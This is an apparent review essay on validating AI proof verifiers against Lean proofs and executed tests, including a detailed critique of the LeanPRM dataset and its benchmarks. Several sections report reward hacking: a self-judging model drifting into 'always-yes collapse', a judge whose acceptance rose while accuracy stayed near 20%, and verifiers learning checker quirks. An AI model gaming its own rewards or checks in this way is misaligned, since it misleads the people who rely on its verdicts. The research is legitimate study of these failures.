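# Checking natural-language verifiers against Lean proofs and executed tests

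## Why a verifier needs an outside check, and what Lean and tests can certify

A natural-language verifier is an AI model that reads a proof, a solution or an explanation of code in ordinary language and judges whether it is correct. Some return only pass or fail, while others give a score and list the faults they found. Researchers build them because otherwise an expert usually has to read every proof. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) describes grading as a bottleneck in research on mathematical AI that recurs at every step when a system writes, criticises and revises its own work.

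Verifiers also help to train other models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When a verifier supplies the score, training promotes whatever the verifier accepts, including work with errors it misses. Measuring how often the verifier misses errors requires an anchor, an outside check whose result does not depend on the verifier. Mathematics and programming have unusually good anchors. A program can check each step of a formal proof written in the language Lean, and a test suite can run code and compare the results with the expected ones.

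### How a verifier drifts

A model that both writes answers and judges them can earn more reward by writing better answers or by judging more leniently, and the reward looks the same either way. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow instructions and let it mark its own responses against checklists. The model became more lenient, and its score on a rule-checked benchmark fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 training steps while the reward it gave itself rose. They call this "always-yes collapse". To prevent it, they added labelled examples to the verifier's training and penalised it for approving everything. The result shows that this can happen, but because the task was instruction following, it doesn't show how common the problem is among judges of proofs.

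Freezing the verifier during training closes that route, but the generator keeps changing, and its answers move away from the kind the verifier can handle. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty training rewards. In one, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Updating the verifier on its own verdicts does not obviously help either. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) tracked how well a verifier's scores correlated with those of an outside panel in an experiment with image models. The correlation recovered briefly each time the verifier was updated on its own labels, but the peaks fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over the rounds of training.

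### Where DeepSeekMath-V2's labels came from

DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof-writing model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned first from labels supplied by people and later from labels it supplied itself. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) gathered 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier model write candidate proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained the verifier to predict the experts' scores. For an expert score *s* and a predicted score *s′*, the main part of the reward was 1 − |*s′* − *s*|.

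A verifier could earn that reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented the flaws it described. So experts also scored the verifier's written analyses, and the team used those scores to train a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the flaws described in an analysis are real. With the meta-verifier's score added to the reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the meta-verifier itself.

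As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find. The team first had the verifier write several analyses of each proof to point human annotators to possible faults. In the last two training iterations, an automated pipeline replaced the annotators entirely. For each new proof, the verifier wrote a batch of analyses, and the meta-verifier voted several times on each analysis that reported a fault. If the meta-verifier upheld enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it upheld no reported fault, the proof received a 1.

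The automatic labels still depend on expert judgments, and the procedure is much more careful than asking a model once. It is weakest when it assigns a label of 1, because if every analysis misses a fault, the flawed proof enters the training data as correct and the next verifier is trained on it. The generator also starts from the verifier's weights, and from the second iteration on the verifier starts from a checkpoint that combines both skills, so a blind spot could well pass between them. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks found the automatic labels well aligned with expert judgment, but they give no agreement rate.

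Their evaluations divide in a similar way. On 91 in-house problems, the final verifier graded the proofs used to compare DeepSeekMath-V2 with its competitors. For the contest results, which include five of six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, experts read the highest-scoring proofs. The contest results are much better evidence that the proofs are good. They are less informative about how often the verifier errs, although Shao and colleagues report that the fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 verification attempts.

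### What a Lean proof certifies

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant for writing mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check it. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and proved theorems, as the main reason for using it. A short theorem looks like this:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
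    Even (a + b) := by
  exact Even.add ha hb
```

The first two lines state that if the natural numbers *a* and *b* are both even, then so is *a* + *b*. The names `ha` and `hb` stand for the two assumptions. The third line is the proof, which applies the Mathlib theorem `Even.add` to those assumptions. Mathlib also defines `Even`. Lean expands the text into a fully explicit proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks every step. If the last line contained only `ha`, Lean would reject the file, because `ha` proves only that *a* is even.

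In Lean, the placeholder `sorry` can stand in for an unfinished proof. Lean gives a warning but lets other theorems build on the unproved one. `sorry` relies on an axiom that, as Lean's documentation warns, can prove anything. A `sorry` is harder to notice in a lemma that the theorem relies on than in the theorem itself, because the editor still puts its tick marks beside the theorem. The command `#print axioms` exposes it by listing every axiom that the proof depends on. A finished proof should normally depend on none beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

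The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, because Lean code can run arbitrary commands while it compiles and can change how Lean interprets a statement. The guide's strictest check uses a tool called comparator. A person writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel and checks that it proves the intended statement.

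The kernel can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike of them in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Breitner had not, however, seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being told to. The usual defence is to run several checkers written by different people, in the hope that they do not share a bug.

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement, and several checkers accepted the exported proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all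 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms.

Such checks establish only the formal statement. A human reader or another fallible model must judge whether it means the same as the original problem. Suppose the original claim was that the sum of two *odd* numbers is even, and a translator wrote the theorem above by mistake. The Lean proof would still be valid, but it would show nothing about odd numbers. Published benchmarks do contain translation errors.

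A Lean proof of the right statement also does not show that the accompanying informal proof is correct, because a true theorem can have a bad proof. Judging the informal proof requires a faithful formalization, one that follows its steps and preserves any errors in them.

A failed attempt to prove a claim in Lean shows little about whether the claim is true. The claim may be false, but the search may also have stopped too early, Mathlib may lack a definition, or the translation may have turned a true claim into an unprovable one. Even a single step can fail to compile when the mathematics is right, which is why *LeanPRM* (2026), a method for labelling proof steps with Lean, has a second model review the compiler's output. Lean refutes a claim only when it accepts a proof of the negation, so the result is inconclusive if neither the claim nor its negation has been proved.

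### What a test certifies

A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Here is a small Python function with one test:

```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]

assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
```

The function sorts a list and returns the middle item. It passes the test, but it is wrong. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3, but the median is 2.5. The test missed this error because it didn't include a list of even length.

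Test suites with too few tests make this a practical problem. HumanEval is a standard set of programming problems for AI models. Gupta and Joshi cite work that expanded its tests 80-fold, which lowered measured success rates by up to 19.3–28.9%.

A failed test is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the code and the test disagree. If the test for the four-item list had expected 2, it would have failed a correct function. Such errors are most common when nobody has checked the tests. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, a language model wrote extra tests to repair weak suites, and 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

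A Lean proof can confirm a claim, but the lack of a proof rarely shows that the claim is false. A good test suite, by contrast, is better at showing that a program is wrong than that it is right. Studies that compare a verifier with Lean or tests will therefore tend to have firmer evidence about the claims Lean proved and the programs that failed their tests.

### Labels, evidence and measurement

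Researchers use anchors to label training data, to give a verifier evidence while it judges, and to measure the verifier's errors. The same fault in an anchor causes different problems in each role.

When an anchor supplies labels, scattered mistakes seem fairly tolerable. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with clean rewards. However, a different model collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed. Mistakes with a pattern are more dangerous, because a model can learn the pattern during training. In another experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and true accuracy dropped from 85.6% to 0.6%. The models in both experiments were trained to solve problems, but a verifier trained on an anchor's labels would probably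 pick up patterned mistakes similarly.

When an anchor supplies evidence, the verifier receives a compiler message or a test log and reaches the verdict itself. It can then discount a bad test or a clumsy translation, but it can also misread good evidence, so its accuracy still has to be measured.

A verifier is best measured against an outside check that was not used in training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, kept an answer check hidden from a judge and found that the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% during training while true accuracy stayed near 20%. If the check had also supplied the training labels, the judge could have learned the check's mistakes and then looked accurate when measured against it.

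It helps to check a verifier against a second, different kind of evidence. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, trained a judge on human pass/fail labels for proofs, and it became better at matching such labels. But when they tested it on problems with known final answers, the share of solutions it passed that had the right answer rose by only about two points, which is within the noise. They suspect that the judge had mostly learned to notice matters of style, such as missing justifications.

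### Measuring a verifier's errors

A false acceptance occurs when a verifier passes wrong work, and a false rejection occurs when it fails correct work. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong items that the verifier passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct items that it fails. Many papers use "false positive" and "false negative", which is confusing because they differ on which class is positive.

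Plain agreement can hide both rates. Grayzel tested judges on olympiad proofs that human experts had graded, counting 6 or 7 points out of 7 as a pass. In a sample of 200, a judge that fails everything agrees with the humans 71.5% of the time, because the humans failed most of the proofs. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of right items passed and the share of wrong items failed. The fail-everything judge passes none of the right proofs and fails all of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Grayzel uses a related correction, Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, so this judge scores 0.

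On the full benchmark of 1,000 proofs, human graders passed 341. Grayzel's published figures imply these rates:

| Judge | Agreement | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails everything | 65.9% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 27.8% | 4.7% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 9.6% | 18.8% | 85.8% |
| Three models, all must pass | 87.9% | 6.8% | 22.3% | 85.4% |

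Gemma-4-31B and the three-model panel are within two points of each other on balanced accuracy, but they would suit different uses. Gemma accepts more than a quarter of the bad proofs, which would make it a risky source of training reward, while the panel rejects more than a fifth of the good ones.

How far to trust a verifier's pass depends on both its error rates and how much of the work it checks is correct. If a verifier with 10% false acceptance and 10% false rejection checks 1,000 proofs, of which 100 are correct, it passes 90 correct proofs and 90 incorrect ones, so half of the proofs it passes are wrong.

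Coverage is the share of cases on which the anchor gives a usable verdict. Suppose Lean settles 60 of 100 proofs and the verifier agrees with it on 54 of them. The agreement rate on the settled proofs is 90%, but even if Lean's verdicts are all correct, the verifier could be right on anywhere from 54 to 94 of the full 100. The settled proofs are also likely to be the easier ones, so the 90% may not carry over to the rest.

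### When the anchor is wrong too

Anchors make mistakes, and these distort the measured agreement. Let *a* be the share of cases on which the anchor is right and *v* the share on which the verifier is right, with two possible verdicts. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

agreement = *av* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *v*).

An anchor that is 95% accurate and a verifier that is 90% accurate agree in 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86 of cases, so the verifier looks four points worse than it is. Even a perfect verifier would score only 95%. When the anchor's accuracy *a* is known, the verifier's accuracy is *v* = (agreement − (1 − *a*)) / (2*a* − 1), which gives 90% for an agreement of 86%.

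Independence is a strong assumption. With the same two accuracies, agreement could be as low as 85% if the anchor and the verifier never erred on the same case, or as high as 95% if the verifier also made every mistake the anchor made. Shared mistakes make a verifier look better than it is. They are likely when one model both translates a proof into Lean and judges it, or when the verifier was trained on the anchor's labels. Judges from different companies also share mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two independent votes.

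The direction of the anchor's mistakes also matters, because a test suite that passes wrong programs can inflate a verifier's measured false rejection rate. Suppose a test suite passes all of 500 correct programs and 50 of 500 incorrect ones. A perfect verifier rejects those 50, so when measured against the tests it appears to have rejected 50 of 550 correct programs, a false rejection rate of 9%. It is therefore worth having people read a sample of the disagreements before counting them against the verifier.

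### How often human graders agree

Verifiers are usually checked against human grades, which also contain errors. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had 13 judges with olympiad backgrounds mark 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, a problem that clearer instructions would not have fixed.

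Dekoninck and colleagues apply the formula above with the same error rate *p* for both judges. Solving 0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*² gives *p* of about 5%. The true error rate may be somewhat higher, because if one expert misses a subtle error, the other is more likely than average to miss it too, and the two then count as agreeing.

Mahdavi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B matched 87.67% of the corpus's test labels. They compared this with 90.4%, which they took as the accuracy of a human labeller, and concluded that the labels were too noisy for testing strong judges. But 90.4% is the agreement between two graders, and a single grader's accuracy is nearer 95%. If the labels are 95% accurate, a measured 87.67% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 92%. Noise is still a problem for testing the very best judges. Two verifiers with true accuracies of 96% and 98% would differ by less than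 two points against these labels, or about five proofs in a test set of 292.

Mahdavi and colleagues also found that a judge can match many of these labels without reading any mathematics. They wrote a rule that fails every proof for a problem containing the word "triangle", passes any other proof that contains three dashes in a row, and fails the rest. It scored 65.07%, ahead of GPT-4.1. Models often got geometry wrong, and the stronger models happened to separate the parts of their proofs with dashes.

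Agreement is lower when graders use a finer scale. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two annotators scored 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, all with planted errors, on a scale from 0 to 7. They gave the same score 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps more than small ones, was 0.76. On this scale, a verifier that matches a human's exact score on 60% of proofs may therefore be doing about as well as a second human would, but the same rate would be poor on a pass/fail question.

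## LeanPRM: training a proof verifier on labels from Lean

A process reward model is a verifier that judges a solution one step at a time. Training one requires step labels, which mark each step as correct or incorrect, for many thousands of solutions. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label AI-written answers to competition problems. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Labelling long proofs this way would cost more, because fewer people can follow them.

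*LeanPRM* trains a proof verifier on labels from Lean. A model writes each proof in prose and in Lean at the same time, and Lean's result on a formal step becomes the label of the matching sentence. The trained verifier reads only the prose, so Lean is needed only to create the training data. FaithSieve, another system, uses Lean evidence while judging a proof.

### How the pipeline labels a proof

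The researchers began with about 17,800 theorems already stated in Lean, most of them from two public collections, NuminaMath-LEAN and Lean-Workbook. For each theorem a model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, wrote one attempt at a proof in a single pass. Every step paired a sentence of ordinary mathematics with the line of Lean that carries it out. A short proof that 2*t* ≤ 1 + *t*² for every real number *t* has four steps:

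| Prose | Lean |
|---|---|
| The square (*t* − 1)² cannot be negative. | `have h1 : (t-1)^2 ≥ 0 := sq_nonneg (t-1)` |
| Expanding it gives *t*² − 2*t* + 1. | `have h2 : (t-1)^2 = t^2 - 2*t + 1 := by ring` |
| So *t*² − 2*t* + 1 cannot be negative either. | `rw [h2] at h1` |
| Moving 2*t* to the other side gives the result. | `linarith [h1]` |

The model wrote the two versions together, so nobody had to translate a finished proof into Lean, as LeanSide does with flawed proofs. The researchers did not show the model Lean's output while it wrote because they wanted its mistakes, and with that feedback it would have repaired them or given up. They never asked for a wrong proof, so the errors are ones the model made while trying to write a correct proof.

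Lean then compiled the formal version, and a second model call read the theorem, the steps and the compiler's output. If the proof had compiled, the model checked that the prose matched the Lean, and every step was labeled correct. If the proof had failed because of a notation error, such as a missing bracket, the model could try once to fix the Lean without changing the mathematics, and the fix counted only if the proof then compiled. If the failure was mathematical, the model identified the first failing step and assigned the error to one of ten classes. It discarded attempts with an ill-posed theorem, malformed output, or prose that didn't match the Lean.

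When a step fails for a mathematical reason, the pipeline labels that step and every later step incorrect, because the later steps depend on something unproved. This means a step that is valid in itself can be labeled incorrect. If an attempt stops before reaching its conclusion, the pipeline treats the last step as the error.

The researchers also tried to remove clues that would let a verifier guess the label. The writing model had to redo any attempt whose prose used words such as "tactic" or "compiler". Another filter dropped incorrect proofs whose failing step revealed the error with a phrase like "does not follow". It removed 2.3% of the incorrect proofs, compared with 55.2% under an earlier procedure that did not keep the writing model blind. The filter missed some of these phrases. In one published example from the corpus, the proof needs arbitrarily large numbers with a certain property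 but tries *n* = 1, and the failing step contains the words "the weak point of this attempted construction".

After all the filters, including one that followed an audit, the corpus holds 10,634 proofs (6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect) with 152,005 step labels, or about 14 per proof. The source of a theorem predicts the verdict well. Most proofs of Lean-Workbook theorems are correct (4,787 of 5,071), and most proofs of NuminaMath theorems are incorrect (3,978 of 5,312). A verifier that only recognised the source could get 84% of these verdicts right. To remove this shortcut, the researchers repeated the rarer kind of proof within each source until the two kinds were equally common. The drawback is that the few incorrect Lean-Workbook proofs appear roughly 17 times each in the training set.

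### The reward

The researchers trained Qwen3 models, which are small open models from Alibaba, with reinforcement learning. For each proof the model wrote eight analyses, each ending with a label for every step and an overall verdict. The reward for each analysis was

*r* = 0.7*S* + 0.3*V*,

where *V* is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise, and *S* measures the step labels. For a proof that contains an error, *S* = *C* × *I*. Here *C* is the share of the correct steps that the verifier labels correct, and *I* is the share of the incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. (If the very first step is wrong, there are no correct steps and *C* counts as 1.) For a proof without errors, *S* is 1 if the verifier labels every step correct and 0 if it flags any of them.

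*LeanPRM* gives the example of a proof in which steps 1 to 4 are correct and steps 5 and 6 are incorrect. Suppose the verifier flags only step 6. It labels all four correct steps correctly, so *C* = 1, but flags only one of the two incorrect steps, so *I* = 0.5 and *S* = 0.5. Its overall verdict is right, so *r* = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. Flagging both incorrect steps would give *r* = 1.

Because *C* is multiplied by *I*, a verifier that gives every step of this proof the same label gets a step score of 0. Labelling all six steps correct earns 0 overall, and labelling all six incorrect earns only the 0.3 for the verdict. Half of the proofs in the training set are correct, so a verifier that passed everything would average 0.5, while one that failed everything would average only a little over 0.15. A verifier that can't distinguish correct proofs from incorrect ones therefore has some incentive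 to pass them.

Once the verifier has decided that a proof is wrong, however, it can lose less reward by flagging errors too early than too late. In the six-step example, flagging steps 4, 5 and 6 gives *C* = 0.75 and a reward of 0.825, so starting one step too early loses half as much reward as starting one step too late. Starting early also loses less whenever a proof has more correct steps than incorrect ones, though the size of the difference varies.

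### How often a second model agreed with the labels

No person checked the labels. Instead, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 read 100 proofs from the pool as it stood before the last filter. Opus 5 did not see the labels and had to name the first incorrect step, if there was one. It gave a usable answer for 99 proofs:

| Pipeline's label | Opus 5 found no error | Opus 5 found an error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
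| Correct | 51 | 1 | 52 |
| Incorrect | 20 | 27 | 47 |

Opus 5 and the labels agree on 79% of the proofs, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.57. Nearly all the disagreement is over proofs labelled incorrect. Opus 5 found no error in 20 of those 47, while it disputed only 1 of the 52 labelled correct. One would expect this pattern because Lean's acceptance of a proof is much stronger evidence than its rejection. Opus 5 can also miss errors, so some of those 20 labels may be right. When a proof was labelled incorrect, any error Opus 5 found counted as agreement, even though it may not have been at the step the pipeline flagged.

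In a second audit, meant to find the cause, Opus 5 judged 30 flagged steps from each of six of the ten error classes. Four of those six classes describe failures in the Lean code, such as a lemma that did not apply in the form the model had used. The other two, like the four classes left out of the audit, describe mathematical faults, such as a missing case. In each of the four Lean-related classes, Opus 5 found between 23 and 28 of the 30 steps sound. In one such case, a proof shows that 2^*d* − 1 divides 2^*n* − 1 whenever *d* divides *n*. Its third step uses the fact that *x* − *y* divides *x*^*m* − *y*^*m*, but the Lean line cited Mathlib's version of that fact in a form that Mathlib did not accept. The pipeline had labelled that step and the two after it as incorrect.

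The researchers then removed every attempt whose first failure fell into one of the four Lean-related classes, just over a third of the incorrect attempts. This was the right decision, but the remaining labels were still quite noisy. Opus 5 judged 13 of the 30 flagged steps sound in each of the two largest remaining classes, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds. *LeanPRM* attributes this mostly to correct steps whose Lean line failed for formal reasons and which the second model then misclassified as mathematical errors.

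With only 30 steps per class, the true share of sound steps could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 61%. The prompt also told Opus 5 that a proof checker had flagged the step as the first incorrect one, which may have made it more likely to find fault. The two audited classes contained about half of the mathematical errors in the pool, and the audit did not cover the other four mathematical classes. If those four contained no sound steps marked as errors, just over a fifth of the incorrect proofs in the final corpus would still have a sound step marked as their first error. If sound steps were at least as common there as in the two audited classes, the share would be over two-fifths.

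Each mistake of this kind also spoils the labels of the steps that follow. The mistakes are probably more common in sentences that pack a lot of reasoning into one step, because these are harder to write as working Lean. A verifier trained on these labels could learn to distrust condensed arguments even when they are right.

The "correct" labels are much more reliable, but the researchers did not filter the original Lean for `sorry`, its synonym `admit`, or `native_decide`, a command that relies on running compiled code. At least one of the three appears in 605 proofs. A text search found an explicit `sorry` in only one training proof labelled correct, but the researchers did not check what the proofs depend on indirectly.

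### The comparison with human labels

The researchers compared Lean's labels with human ones by training two copies of the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one on LeanPRM and one on PRM800K converted to the same format. Each copy had 500 updates of 64 solutions, which was about three passes through LeanPRM but less than half a pass through PRM800K. They trained a third copy to solve mathematics problems, to see whether that alone would produce a good verifier.

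They tested the models on five benchmarks. LeanPRM-Bench is a set of 200 held-out proofs from their own pipeline, half of them incorrect, and a verifier gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step as the pipeline did. The other four came from other groups:

- For Hard2Verify, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had experts label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that leading models wrote to recent olympiad problems. The score is balanced accuracy on whole solutions.
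- ProcessBench, from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, has 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first error. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones.
- PRMBench consists of correct solutions from PRM800K into which a model inserted errors. The score is first-error accuracy, the share of solutions for which the verifier names the first wrong step.
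- IMO-GradingBench, from Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, has 1,000 human-graded proofs for 30 olympiad-level problems. The LeanPRM researchers counted only fully correct proofs as passes, about 30% of the total, and scored balanced accuracy.

| Model | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
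| Untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Four commercial models | 71.7–80.3 | 81.0–86.0 | 79.8–84.9 | 47.1–48.6 | 80.7–85.4 |

The model trained on LeanPRM beats the one trained on PRM800K on four of the five benchmarks. Each score is an average over three runs of a single trained model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the results would vary with retraining.

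The 14-point lead on LeanPRM-Bench is the least informative, because the test proofs come from the same pipeline as the training data and share its patterns and mistakes. Hard2Verify is independent, but its annotators used a similar standard, marking a step wrong if it lacked support or depended on an earlier mistake. The 9.4-point lead on IMO-GradingBench is the best evidence, because human experts graded whole proofs without any rule about step labels. The PRM800K model was far too lenient on that benchmark, accepting about 79% of the proofs. Combined with its balanced accuracy, this implies that it accepted roughly 75% of the incorrect proofs and rejected roughly 11% of the correct ones.

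The gains over the untrained model are harder to interpret. On Hard2Verify the untrained model scores 37.1, which is worse than chance. The researchers mark an answer wrong if their program can't read it, so part of the improvement probably comes from learning to answer in the required format. Pandit and colleagues tested the untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with their own prompts and up to 32,000 tokens of output, and it scored 77.6. In the LeanPRM evaluation the same model scored 52.4 before training and 66.7 after. The PRM800K model was trained on the same format, so the comparison between the two trained models is much fairer.

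A larger model did not help much either. After training on LeanPRM, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.0 on LeanPRM-Bench, compared with 74.7 for the model half its size.

### The loss on ProcessBench

On ProcessBench, the PRM800K model scores eight points higher than the LeanPRM model, and training on LeanPRM brings almost no gain over the untrained model. *LeanPRM* attributes most of this to a difference in labelling convention. If a solution asserts something true without proving it and goes on to the right answer, that step is labelled an error in LeanPRM. In ProcessBench, a missing justification is an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. A verifier trained on LeanPRM would therefore flag some steps too early and lose credit for them.

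A separate, longer training run provides suggestive evidence for this explanation. Across three checkpoints, the number of flags that fell before the human-marked error rose from 158 to 236 to 379. However, the training data changed between the first two checkpoints, and the researchers say they have not tested the explanation directly. They could do so by having people judge whether each flag in a sample of the early ones marks a real gap. The reward may also encourage early flags, since it often penalises them less than late ones.

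Overlap between training and test problems could have helped the PRM800K model. ProcessBench takes some of its problems from the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and Lightman and colleagues included 4,500 problems from that test set in PRM800K. When Zheng and colleagues trained their own verifier on PRM800K, they first removed the problems that also appear in ProcessBench. *LeanPRM* describes no such step for its baseline. The solutions differ, so the advantage may be small. If the overlap were important, the PRM800K model's lead should be largest on the MATH part of ProcessBench.

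### Choosing one proof out of sixteen

A verifier can also help choose the best of several attempts at the same problem. To test this, the researchers drew 16 of the roughly 33 graded proofs for each problem in IMO-GradingBench. They then picked one at random from the proofs the verifier accepted, or from all 16 if it accepted none. The chosen proof was correct 35.9% of the time with the LeanPRM model, 33.2% with the PRM800K model, and 32.4% with a random choice without a verifier.

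A gain of 3.5 points is small for a verifier with a balanced accuracy of 66.4%. When 30% of proofs are correct, that accuracy implies that at least 39% of the proofs the verifier accepts across the whole benchmark are correct, a gain of at least nine points. One likely reason for the gap is that problems differ in difficulty. Luong and colleagues found fewer correct proofs on the harder problems, so a verifier can raise its overall accuracy by rejecting more proofs when a problem looks hard. That does not help it choose between 16 proofs of the same theorem. Choosing at random when the verifier rejects all 16 would also reduce the gain.

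### The 26 proofs that all four commercial models mislabel

The researchers tested four commercial models on LeanPRM-Bench: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. On 26 of the 200 proofs, each of the four gave at least one step a different label from the benchmark's. If the models' errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such proof given their average accuracies, so the 26 must have something in common. They might be unusually hard, the models might share a blind spot (Claude models also wrote the proofs), or the benchmark's labels might be wrong.

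One of the two examples in *LeanPRM* appears to be mislabeled. The theorem is that any 1,985 different whole numbers whose prime factors are all below 26 include four whose product is a perfect fourth power. There are nine primes below 26, so each number has one of 2⁹ = 512 patterns of odd and even exponents. Two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a perfect square. Step 5 is the claim that *n* such numbers contain at least (*n* − 512)/2 separate pairs of this kind. As long as more than 512 numbers remain, two must share a pattern, so one can set that pair aside and repeat with the rest.

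The benchmark labels step 5 an unjustified assumption, but the step's argument works as written in prose, because each time a pair is removed, *n* falls by 2 and the number of pairs still needed falls by 1. The gap is in step 6, which assumes that the pairs' products all have different square roots. Two pairs can have the same one, since 1 × 36 and 4 × 9 both equal 6². Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step 6, so their labels appear better than the benchmark's. Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 accepted every step.

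In the other example, the proof stops at step 19 without reaching its conclusion. That step only defines *S* as a certain sum. All four models labelled all 19 steps correct, while the benchmark labels the last one incorrect. A good verifier should fail the proof because it is incomplete. But a definition can't be false, and the prompt did not tell the models to mark the last step of an unfinished proof as incorrect.

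A LeanPRM verifier trained for longer labelled 8 of the 26 proofs exactly as the benchmark does. These two examples are among the eight, and the researchers say the others also follow the checker's conventions. This suggests the verifier did better on them mainly because it had learned how the pipeline assigns labels. It also got a label wrong on 12 of the 128 proofs that all four commercial models labelled correctly, and in one case it accepted a false algebraic identity.

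The researchers use Opus 5 in two ways that are in some tension. In the audit, they treated its disagreement with a label as evidence against the label, and removed over a third of the incorrect attempts partly on that basis, but on the benchmark they count the same kind of disagreement as a mistake by Opus 5. Wrong labels were a larger problem before they applied the new filter to the benchmark and replaced 30 of its 100 incorrect proofs, which had failed for Lean-related reasons. The audit suggests that some of the current 100 are also mislabeled, in which case a perfect reader would score well below 100%. Mathematicians could find out how far below by reading the 26 proofs.

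### The missing control

LeanPRM differs from PRM800K in the source of the labels, the kind of text (full proofs instead of solutions with a short final answer), the model that wrote the text and how strict the labels are. The gains could come from any of these differences. The researchers acknowledge that they did not train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a model judge, so they cannot say how much of the improvement is due to Lean.

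That experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could have Opus 5, or another strong model, label the 10,264 training proofs from the prose alone, then repeat the training with nothing else changed. The result is hard to predict. Opus 5 disagreed with a large share of Lean's "incorrect" labels, so the two training sets would differ considerably, and the audit suggests that Opus 5's labels might be better for those proofs. Lean's labels would be better wherever a proof contains an error that Opus 5 can't detect.

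Other groups have trained verifiers without a formal checker. *ProofVerifier* (2026) takes its labels from agreement among several models, with human audits, and reports better judgments across different styles of proof. *ScalePRM* (2025) uses models to label steps without human annotation or known answers. Neither used LeanPRM's proofs, so they show only that a model judge is a serious alternative to a formal checker. LeanPRM's labels also depend on a model, which classifies failures as mathematical or not and checks whether the prose matches the Lean code.

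### FoVer: training on formal steps and testing on prose

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to match prose to formal steps by training on the formal steps themselves. In its method, FoVer, models write formal solutions to logic puzzles and simple word problems. Z3, a program that tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, checks the steps in the logic puzzles. Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean, checks the steps in the word problems. The training set has 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong.

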